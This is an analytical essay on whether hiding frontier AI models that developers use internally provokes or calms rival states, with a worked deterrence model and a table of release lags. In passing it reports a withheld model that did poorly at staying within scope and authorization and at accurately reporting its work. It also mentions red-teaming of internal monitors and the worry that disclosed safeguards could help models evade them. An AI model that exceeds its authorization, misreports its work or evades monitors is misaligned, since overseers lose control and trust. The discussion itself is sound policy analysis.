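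Some critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage could work even among well-informed governments. Barnett and Scher, citing an analysis by Abecassis, say it requires clear red lines that others can monitor and that the deterring state has communicated. That state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threat must be large enough to change the other side's behaviour. A rival cannot monitor a red line such as "no secret recursion" from outside.

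Barnett and Scher have doubts about the threat too. States have usually carried out sabotage in wartime, and destroying a data centre would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side repairs the weaknesses its opponent has used. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, as they do for an American government project to race for dominance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, so they have a competing proposal to defend. They say they are considerably uncertain and present most of these points as open questions.

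The first partial answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that AI developers are easy to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough. This is their most convincing answer, since a foreign agency reading the staff's messages would probably learn of an automated research effort soon after it began. But this answer holds only while developers remain that easy to penetrate, and they are under pressure to improve their security.

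Knowledge gained through espionage is also hard for a rival to use, because the rival may lose its source by revealing what it knows. If it says nothing, the leader doesn't know that the rival is watching and has less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and secret intelligence is a poor way to create that.

Their evidence on computing power gives another possible answer. They report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, and say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. A rival could use this to estimate what a country is able to train. It would learn much less about whether the country has trained it, or whether a given data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

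They could also reply that deterrence doesn't require proof. In their account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That makes the threat more robust, because a leading state can't count on a rival's ignorance to protect it. But a threat based on belief will sometimes be carried out against projects that pose no such risk, as in Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, and behaving well then gives a leading state less protection.

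### Security that stops thieves but lets rivals look

For the threat of sabotage to work, Barnett and Scher say, developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this level of security, which would defend AI companies against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but not against the most capable states.

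They argue that the lower target is easier to meet as well as better for stability. Keeping out a superpower could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, they say, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. They expect such a programme to fail and to increase the risk of sabotage while it was under way.

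A developer probably could not deliberately keep its security loose enough for rivals to follow its progress but tight enough to stop them from stealing its models. An intruder who can read research messages may also be able to copy the model, giving the rival a stronger AI. But if developers kept out every foreign intelligence service and no inspections replaced the spying, rivals would lose their best view of frontier AI just as it became most important to them. People who call for tighter security seldom consider this drawback.

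Barnett and Scher propose that governments agree early to avoid secret projects, before anyone has a lead worth hiding. They suggest tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They think that without such agreements, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable AI projects. Tracking would show where the chips are, but a rival worried about automated research would still need the developer's cooperation or a spy to learn what the chips are doing.

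## The views that favour telling the government or telling everyone

A developer can hide a model from foreign rivals without hiding it from everybody, and most people who write about internal deployment want someone outside the company to know more. Some would tell only the developer's own government, while others would publish part of what the developer knows. Since September 2026 the United States and China have also been trying to set up a way to tell each other when something goes wrong. Few of these proposals began with the question of how a frightened rival would react.

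### Telling the government and guarding the models

Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, writing in AI Frontiers, want the US government to require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. When they wrote in 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examined models for national security risks before release, and they want it to start earlier in a model's development. They also want the government to share intelligence about attackers, stage mock attacks like those a hostile state could mount, and help companies reach the highest of the five security levels, which they think no company could afford alone.

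The government would then know which models exist and what they can do. The public would learn little before release, and rivals would learn nothing if the security worked. Delaney and Acharya call the time between a capability's appearance inside the company and its release an "adaptation buffer". During that time, cybersecurity firms could use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic made this kind of arrangement when it lent Mythos Preview to defenders.

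Covino and Delaney add that it would be a strategic failure if American leaders, without such reports, first learned of a powerful model after a thief had used it against the country. This is a good argument, and it's hard to see who would dispute it. Delaney co-wrote both articles, though, so they are not independent sources.

These writers expect a rival to steal or sabotage internal models. In 2025, Covino and Delaney cited estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. Stealing a model only after its release would leave a rival months behind, while stealing an internal model would let it catch up at once. Chinese companies could then use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would weaken American export controls. Delaney and Acharya worry most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, because China has more energy infrastructure and is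 willing to build on a large scale. They also fear that a saboteur could corrupt a model that helps train its successors, spreading the fault to later generations.

A rival that mainly wants to steal models has little reason to destroy a data centre it can steal from, and better security is the obvious defence. But if the rival mainly fears domination, better security may alarm it further, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned about fortified data centres. The argument for telling only the government is much stronger if the rival wants to steal than if it fears domination, and its defenders rarely discuss the second possibility.

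Telling the government also increases the number of people who can leak. Delaney and Acharya themselves report that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to the developer xAI. They suggest security clearances for key company staff, but this leak came from a government employee.

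Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes further. He is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so his support for secrecy here carries some weight. He was responding to Amodei's proposal for a law requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans, which he thinks would do nothing to keep spies out. He points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. He also cites attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a technique that reconstructs a small model's design from the power consumption of the hardware running it.

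He proposes three risk tiers. Developers of low-risk models would disclose minimal information to the public and otherwise face no regulation. Developers of intermediate models would have to be transparent and carry out safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy around their most sensitive assets, such as model weights. High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting, and the government would audit the data centres. The criteria for the top tier would include a model's ability to make autonomous decisions and plan strategically, and how well its goals withstand attempts to change them.

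The public would therefore learn most about the middle tier and almost nothing about the top one. If a company abruptly stopped publishing evaluations after years of doing so, a foreign analyst could infer that its newest model had most likely crossed the threshold. Classification would then hide the details of a dangerous model but reveal that it exists, which is roughly what opponents of concealment fear.

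### When supervision looks like a state programme

If the American government did everything these writers ask, federal officials would examine unreleased models, intelligence agencies would help guard the companies, and senior researchers would hold security clearances. An analyst in Beijing would see companies that the state inspects, protects and sometimes silences, and would find it hard to tell whether the government was supervising them or commanding them.

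American writing on the subject encourages the more alarming reading. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) opens by claiming that private laboratories believe they are close to artificial superintelligence, which could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. It calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project", after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Arnold doubts that the country needs a full programme of that kind, but a Chinese official might not see much difference between his top tier and the commission's recommendation.

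A rival that mistook government supervision of AI developers for government control would have more to fear, because the state would know exactly how far ahead its companies were and has the armed forces to exploit that lead. But keeping the government ignorant would not solve this, since it could then neither restrain its developers nor honestly deny a rival's false suspicion.

The fear of a disguised state programme is therefore a stronger argument against secret rules than against confidential reports. If the law on what companies must report is public, a rival can see what the government is entitled to know and what it can do about it, even though the reports stay closed. By contrast, the White House had still not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold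 (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right had asked for its release. Publishing it would also inform foreign governments, at little risk to any model.

### Telling the public, up to a point

Most transparency proposals would tell regulators far more than the public. Under the "targeted transparency" that Stix and colleagues propose, a developer would write a system card before using a model internally and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They drew on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which repeatedly provide for targeted sharing of safety information. They also suggest that the government offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for transparency.

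This is close to what Delaney and Acharya want, but for different reasons. Stix and colleagues worry about losing control of a model that secretly pursues its own goals, and about a company secretly gaining enough power to disrupt democracy. They are not much concerned with rival states. A confidential report would reveal a company's hidden power to the government, but it would not protect the public from a government that wanted to share in that power.

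Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, come nearer to telling everyone. They propose a public summary, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted outside evaluators. They cover any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

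| Category | What a developer would report | Main benefit | Main risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, relation to public models, share of computing power that internal models use | Outsiders can follow internal progress and spot jumps | Competitors learn the research strategy and may speed up | Delay publication, summarise, or tell regulators only |
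| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, share of changes to training that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Competitors learn working methods, and the public may object | Publish broad summaries and give trusted parties the detail |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to evade safeguards | Redact, and send detail over secure channels |
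| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how staff report problems | Outsiders can see who controls powerful systems | Companies may avoid examining themselves too closely | Publish summaries and keep outside reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can manage most of the risk in every category. They have some evidence on safeguards from a METR researcher, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They are less comfortable about computing power. They think competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research if they saw a developer move a large share of its computing power from customers to internal models. In that case, they would share the figure only with regulators or with third parties under non-disclosure agreements.

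A worried rival state would want that figure more than almost any other, since satellites can't supply it. A low internal share would reassure the rival, while a high one would confirm its fears. If developers published the figure only while it was low, rivals would soon learn to treat its absence as bad news.

Charnock and colleagues also identify four priorities that they think would bring large benefits at little risk to companies. Developers would disclose which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards exist, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The second disclosure would tell the public what a developer's unreleased models can do, including any sudden advance in offensive hacking. This may pose little risk to the company, but its government might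 object to making the information public.

A foreign analyst can learn a good deal from even a broad summary. Anthropic has said that its staff became, on average, four times as productive when using Mythos Preview, and an analyst can include that number in an estimate of American progress without having access to the model.

The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. It sensibly prefers regular reports to system cards, since a card published with a release won't cover a model that stays inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that outsiders can't easily check a report without access to the models. They reply that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. That might satisfy a regulator with legal powers over the company,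 but a foreign government has no such powers and might suspect that Washington had approved any omissions.

Still, regular publication has an advantage over the risk-free diplomatic statements that Fearon discounted. If a company publishes false figures, an employee may contradict them or a regulator may punish the company. A rival could reasonably trust a long series of such reports more than an ambassador's promise.

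### Reports on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focuses on the part of internal deployment that a rival would probably fear most, the role of AI in developing new models. On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on an ARI framework that would give Washington "a closer look" at that role. ARI had described a similar scheme in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

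The August blueprint covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total arithmetic. Each would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. ARI borrowed this timetable from the reports American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The filings would show how much computing power goes to autonomous work and how much of the models' output a person checks.

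ARI gives three reasons for singling out automated research. It speeds up progress in every other dangerous field, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, and the companies that hold the evidence on whether AI can improve itself at a runaway pace have an incentive to keep it private. A government holding these filings would be much better placed to settle that dispute. It could also halt development or internal use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

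The filings would be confidential. The public, and therefore any rival, would get summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual government report combining the developers' information. ARI says little about what foreign states would do with this. It mainly treats the detailed filings as trade secrets and sensitive material that need protection.

An annual report drawn from a handful of companies could reveal that the country was automating its research quickly without revealing which company was responsible. That protects the leading developer from theft. But a rival that learned of the rapid progress would have a reason to be afraid and no particular project to target, which favours more destructive kinds of attack. ARI's compromise therefore works best when progress is slow, since the same report could then calm a rival.

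Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* leans further towards publication. The first of its 23 proposed measures is for companies and industry bodies to share information publicly about trends and risks in automated AI research, and the second is for Congress to legislate for transparency about how companies manage those risks.

Amodei has already released some information of this sort. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the outline for legislation he published on 30 November. It includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model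 by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A rival government could take the delay as a sign of restraint or as a chance to catch up, but it cannot confirm that the delay happened. Amodei wrote in the same outline that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so Beijing is unlikely to think he slowed down for its benefit.

### Telling the rival in confidence

Terrorists, criminals and commercial competitors read public reports too. A private message to a rival government avoids that problem, and is easiest to justify when something has gone wrong. If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American machines by an unannounced system. An early call might prevent retaliation. Similarly, a government whose training run had failed could ask its rival about sabotage before striking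 back.

However, the listener would have to believe the caller, and a state that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. The caller would need to support the explanation, for example with records of what the model did or help in shutting it down. The caller would also have to know about the model. A government that hasn't made its developers report their internal models can't tell a rival much about them, so confidential diplomacy depends on some version of the reporting that Delaney and Acharya want.

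Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a first step in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

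The channel is supposed to help calm serious incidents, but according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Even a well-run channel would not reveal most of the hidden frontier progress, because a model that steadily gets better at AI research without anything going wrong is not an incident.

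Trump was clearer about what he would not share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, said that China wanted to stop American progress, and ruled out slowing down. He evidently expects a rival to use whatever it learns to catch up. Yet he publicly told China that it was far behind and would stay there, while refusing it any way to judge what the lead consisted of. Chinese officials may discount the boast, but if they believe it, it is the information most likely to alarm them.

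Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is important but thinly sourced, and other accounts describe something narrower. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

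More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so both governments could honour it while a company's unreleased model designed its own successor. None of these accounts mentions inspections or any duty to tell the other side about unreleased models. Competition over hardware also continued. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting, and Bessent said the limits on sales would stay.

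Confidential or loosely worded understandings between the US and Chinese governments have a poor record. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that several informal deals collapsed in 2025 because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. Those deals mostly concerned trade, where each government can at least count the other's shipments. An understanding about unreleased models would be harder to check, and if it broke down, each side might conclude that the other had used the talks to hide something.

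## A worked model of when silence calms a rival

People who favor hiding frontier AI progress and people who worry about hiding it disagree about how a rival reacts when it can't see that progress. The simple model below shows that either side can be right, depending on how suspicious the rival already is. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate how real governments behave.

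### The rival's choice

A rival state assigns probability p to the possibility that another country's developers have an unreleased model that gives them a decisive lead. If the rival does nothing, it loses L if the lead is decisive and nothing otherwise. If it sabotages the leader, it loses C in either case, and we assume for now that sabotage always works. The expected loss from doing nothing is pL, so the rival sabotages the leader if pL is greater than C.

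With C at 10 and L at 100, the threshold is 10 per cent. A rival that puts the probability of a decisive lead at 5 per cent expects to lose 5 by waiting and 10 by sabotaging, so it waits. At 20 per cent it expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it sabotages. If the leader discloses everything and the rival believes it, the rival sabotages only when the lead is decisive.

| Rival's initial belief that the lead is decisive | Leader stays silent | Leader credibly discloses everything |
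|---|---|---|
| 5% | No attack | Attack in 5% of cases |
| 20% | Attack in every case | Attack in 20% of cases |

If the leader stays silent, the first rival does not attack but the second always does, and in four cases out of five the project it attacks posed no threat. Silence benefits only leaders that have a decisive lead. A harmless leader gains nothing by hiding from the first rival, which would have left it alone anyway, and is attacked if it hides from the second.

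The rival is always better off knowing. Full information cuts its average loss from 5 to 0.5 at a belief of 5 per cent, and from 10 to 2 at 20 per cent. The saving peaks at 9 when the rival's belief is exactly at its threshold for attacking, so a government that can't decide whether to attack has the strongest reason to spy.

### What moves the threshold

If sabotage works only half the time, the same cost of 10 prevents only half the expected loss, so the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Real methods differ in both cost and reliability. A missile strike on a data centre would probably succeed but at a very high cost to the attacker. Blackmailing an insider to corrupt training data, another tactic that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, has a lower cost but is less likely to work.

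Suppose covert sabotage costs 3 and works half the time, while a missile strike costs 40 and always works. The rival does nothing when its suspicion is below 6 per cent, uses covert sabotage between 6 and 74 per cent, and launches missiles above that. Suppose concealment then makes the right training run so hard to find that covert sabotage works only one time in ten. The rival now does nothing below 30 per cent, but switches to missiles at about 41 per cent. Hiding the target calms a mildly suspicious rival and makes a very suspicious one more destructive, so both views of concealment can be right about the same policy.

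The leader can also try to lower L. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things a rival may doubt: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. The first two doubts determine p, and the third affects L. If the rival sees only an even chance that a dominant America would crush it, L falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent, without anybody revealing a model.

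Patell and Guest therefore think a state might avoid preventive war by making its rivals only somewhat more confident of its intentions. They acknowledge that a government's intentions can change with its personnel or as it gains power, and that a state with a decisive lead may see the penalty for breaking a promise as trivial. They also note that writers differ enormously on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette's group at RAND at the low end. In the model's terms, much of that disagreement is about which side of the threshold rivals are on.

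### Silence as a signal

So far, silence has left the rival's belief unchanged, but the rival can also ask why the leader is silent. Suppose that 60 per cent of harmless leaders publish proof that they are harmless, and that leaders with a decisive lead never publish anything. Among 1,000 leaders facing a rival that starts at 5 per cent, 50 have a decisive lead and stay silent. Of the other 950, 570 disclose and 380 stay silent. So 50 of the 430 silent leaders have a decisive lead, and silence raises the rival's belief to about 11.6 per cent. This is past the threshold, so the rival attacks every silent leader.

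So the rival attacks in 43 per cent of cases, mostly when the leader is harmless. It would never attack if every leader kept quiet, and it would attack in 5 per cent of cases if every harmless leader disclosed, so partial disclosure is the worst of the three. The attacks begin once about 53 per cent of harmless leaders disclose. If the rival instead starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader is dangerous, the same partial disclosure helps, because it cuts attacks from 100 to 52 per cent of cases.

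Voluntary transparency could therefore harm the companies that don't take part. When one developer publishes a thorough account of its internal models, its competitors' silence looks more suspicious, even if they are silent for ordinary commercial reasons. The effect is probably small for now, because developers rarely describe a model before launch and a rival would expect silence from almost any of them.

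### Why silence doesn't give everything away

Economists worked out the extreme version of this effect for sellers and buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples, who may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, the seller might as well tell them everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

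An AI leader that fears attack wants to look weak. It would claim that its best unreleased model is no stronger than some limit, and a rival would assume that the model was exactly that strong. The least dangerous leaders would disclose first. Those still silent would then look more dangerous, so the least dangerous of them would disclose next, and so on until only leaders with a decisive capability were silent. The rival would then attack exactly those leaders, as it would under full disclosure.

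This chain of disclosures depends on proof that an AI developer would struggle to give. Grossman assumes that buyers can check the seller's statement at no cost after the sale, and Milgrom points out that his buyer can even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". A developer can prove that a model has some ability by demonstrating it, but a frightened rival wants proof that the developer isn't hiding a stronger model, which is much harder to give.

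Grossman argues that when nobody can check a good's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against something visible, such as a car breaking down. A leader could similarly accept a penalty if it ever used its AI to coerce the rival. But a warranty does little for the buyer if the seller will control the courts by the time the buyer complains. Patell and Guest see this problem with promises made before a decisive lead.

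Silence also reveals less if weak states want to look strong. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt abroad because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. In its model, a big power faces a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. Some leaders of the big power would attack regardless, some never would, and opportunists would attack if they found the small power unarmed.

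If inspectors always reveal the truth, the small power tries to arm every time, because an unarmed state invites opportunists. If it can refuse inspection, doubt about whether it is armed protects it, and it arms less often if weapons are expensive enough. If weapons are more expensive still, every kind of leader in the big power also prefers this doubt. Small powers that have weapons keep quiet too, since revealing them could convince the big power that it faces a reckless regime. Because armed and unarmed states both stay silent, the big power learns little from their silence.

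In their model, the big power attacks a country it thinks is weak, whereas the AI rival attacks one it thinks is strong. The motive for bluffing still applies. A country that is behind in AI, or a company that is raising money, may be happy for others to suspect that it has something in reserve. If such motives mean that only 20 per cent of harmless leaders disclose, silence raises the rival's belief that the leader is dangerous from 5 to just 6.2 per cent, and the rival does not attack.

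A leader can also remove the signal by committing to silence before it has anything to hide. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which an AI gives public advice to an attacker and a defender, and treats an adviser committed from the outset to silence as equivalent to no adviser. By the same reasoning, if every developer in a country had always been bound to say nothing about unreleased models, silence would leave a rival's 5 per cent belief at 5 per cent. The rule would not help against a rival that started at 20 per cent.

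### Disclosing just enough

The leader can do better than full disclosure against that more suspicious rival. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows why with the example of a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate but must report the result. The judge starts with a 30 per cent belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge never convicts with no evidence, and convicts 30 per cent of the time with perfect evidence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates, or 60 per cent of defendants.

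A leader whose rival sees a 20 per cent chance that its project is decisive could likewise accept an inspection that never flags a harmless project and flags five in nine decisive ones. The inspection raises a flag in 11 per cent of cases, and the rival then attacks. Without a flag, the rival's belief that the project is decisive falls to 10 per cent and it waits. This imperfect inspection leads to fewer attacks than a perfect one, which would lead to an attack in 20 per cent of cases.

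There are two catches. The leader must be unable to suppress a bad result, since otherwise the rival would treat a missing report as a flag. The rival also gains nothing from such an imprecise inspection, because its average loss, counting the decisive leads the inspection misses, would be 10, the same as if it attacked at once. It would insist on a more accurate inspection, and the two governments would end up bargaining over how much the inspectors may see.

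### A rival that plans for the worst

A rival's analysts may estimate p, the chance of a decisive hidden lead, at between 2 and 30 per cent, with 5 per cent as the best guess. If the rival acts on the best guess, it waits. Under worst-case planning, it acts on the most dangerous possibility the evidence does not exclude, so it uses 30 per cent, expects to lose 30 by waiting, and attacks.

This rival is reassured only if the top of its range falls below 10 per cent, so evidence that lowers just the best guess makes no difference. A disclosure could even raise the best guess and still prevent an attack. If inspectors narrowed the range to 4–8 per cent, with 6 as the best guess, the worst-case planner would not attack. A leader that looked only at the best guess would conclude that openness had backfired.

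*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* uses a similar idea to model American policy towards Taiwan. In the model, the United States leaves others unable even to put odds on whether it would defend the island. China is deterred as if the United States would intervene, while Taiwan builds up its own defences as if it would not. Ambiguity helps there because the United States wants China to be cautious, and caution means not attacking. A rival that fears a hidden AI lead may think that attacking is the cautious choice.

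### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is retaliation. If the rival expects to lose 30 from retaliation for its sabotage, C rises to 40 and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. That makes silence safer, provided the leader could trace the attack and the rival knows it.

The game is also played only once. Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated, and if it took five rounds to stop the leader, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Barnett and Scher think that repeated sabotage might stop working, and that slow-moving governments may not develop the methods in time.

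The basic model assumes that disclosure is beyond doubt, but proof doesn't have to be perfect. A rival that starts out seeing a 20 per cent chance that the leader has a decisive lead will still accept a reassuring report if such a leader could fake one less than about 44 per cent of the time. If the rival starts at 50 per cent, that limit falls to about 11 per cent. In practice the rival would also have to guess how often a report could be faked.

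Finally, the model assumes that the lead stays the same size and that the rival must act now or never. A rival that expected to learn the truth while it could still act would do better to wait, even at 20 per cent, because it would then carry out sabotage only if it needed to. If the lead might grow out of reach first, waiting at 20 per cent is worthwhile only if the chance of learning too late is below about 44 per cent. The model also leaves out the possibility that a leader might stop building if it expected an attack, as theories of preventive war suggest, or hurry if it saw a close competitor, as in the race models.

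### The facts that would settle it

Whether silence calms a rival or alarms it depends mostly on these questions:

- How far ahead of released models are the ones in use inside developers, and could a gap of that size ever be decisive?
- Is the rival's present belief above or below the point at which it would act?
- What can the rival learn from outside, and would it learn in time?
- Do developers with nothing dangerous to hide tend to disclose, or do they keep quiet like everybody else?
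- Can a leader prove that it has no stronger model, and does its government know enough about its own companies to try?
- Does the rival act on its best guess or on the worst case?
- How well would sabotage work, could the rival repeat it, and what would the leader do in return?
- Could the leader use a hidden advantage without revealing it, and would the rival expect it to?

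## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Outsiders can't test a model they can't use, so the most direct measure of how far unreleased models run ahead is how long a developer's staff have a model before ordinary customers do. Release dates are public, but developers seldom publish the date their own staff started using a model. For most of the models below, the first date is the earliest for which there is public evidence of internal use, so the true lag is probably longer.

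| Model | First known internal use | Announcement | General access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023 | About six months |
| OpenAI's mathematical-olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 | No exact dates |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, after a leak on 26 March | Never; Fable 5 followed in June | 42 days to announcement |
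| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | Launch on 3 September 2026 | Paying users from 4 September | At least 33 days to launch |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | By 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | None by 29 November | At least 82 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | Late September, as a cancelled release | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | No release to count to |

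Mythos Preview has the firmest dates, since Anthropic published the day it opened the model to staff. Astra's dates give only a minimum lag. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI crediting ten results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", and Willison (2026) was already writing about those results on 1 August, in *1st August 2026*. On 3 September, OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days (*GPT-6 Astra*). Business and Pro customers were getting it a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

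OpenAI staff may have had Astra much earlier than August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that the company discovered a disproof of a geometry conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model, and shared it in May. If that model was an early Astra, the lag was at least three months.

New releases don't close the gap for long. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but according to AI Frontiers, OpenAI held it back when it launched GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 customers had a weaker model for mathematics than OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company tried another internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026.

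The table can't include models that developers used and never mentioned, so the longest lags are the ones most likely to be missing.

### The release that OpenAI called off

GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because OpenAI publicly said it was holding the model back and explained why. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was unhappy with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

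OpenAI continued to release other models. It released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as close to Astra in intelligence, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Outside observers would have seen a normal series of launches without the strongest model.

It is less clear how much capability the public missed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement, scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at under a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra fell somewhere between the two, customers went without a modest improvement for about seven weeks. But OpenAI chose and ran the tests, and a score on professional work wouldn't show a large gain in hacking or AI research.

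### Mathematics from models nobody outside can use

Developers normally compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and the best released models have begun to reach the maximum scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. A much stronger unreleased model could gain at most two points on the first test and none on the second. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI added unsolved problems to its tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated.

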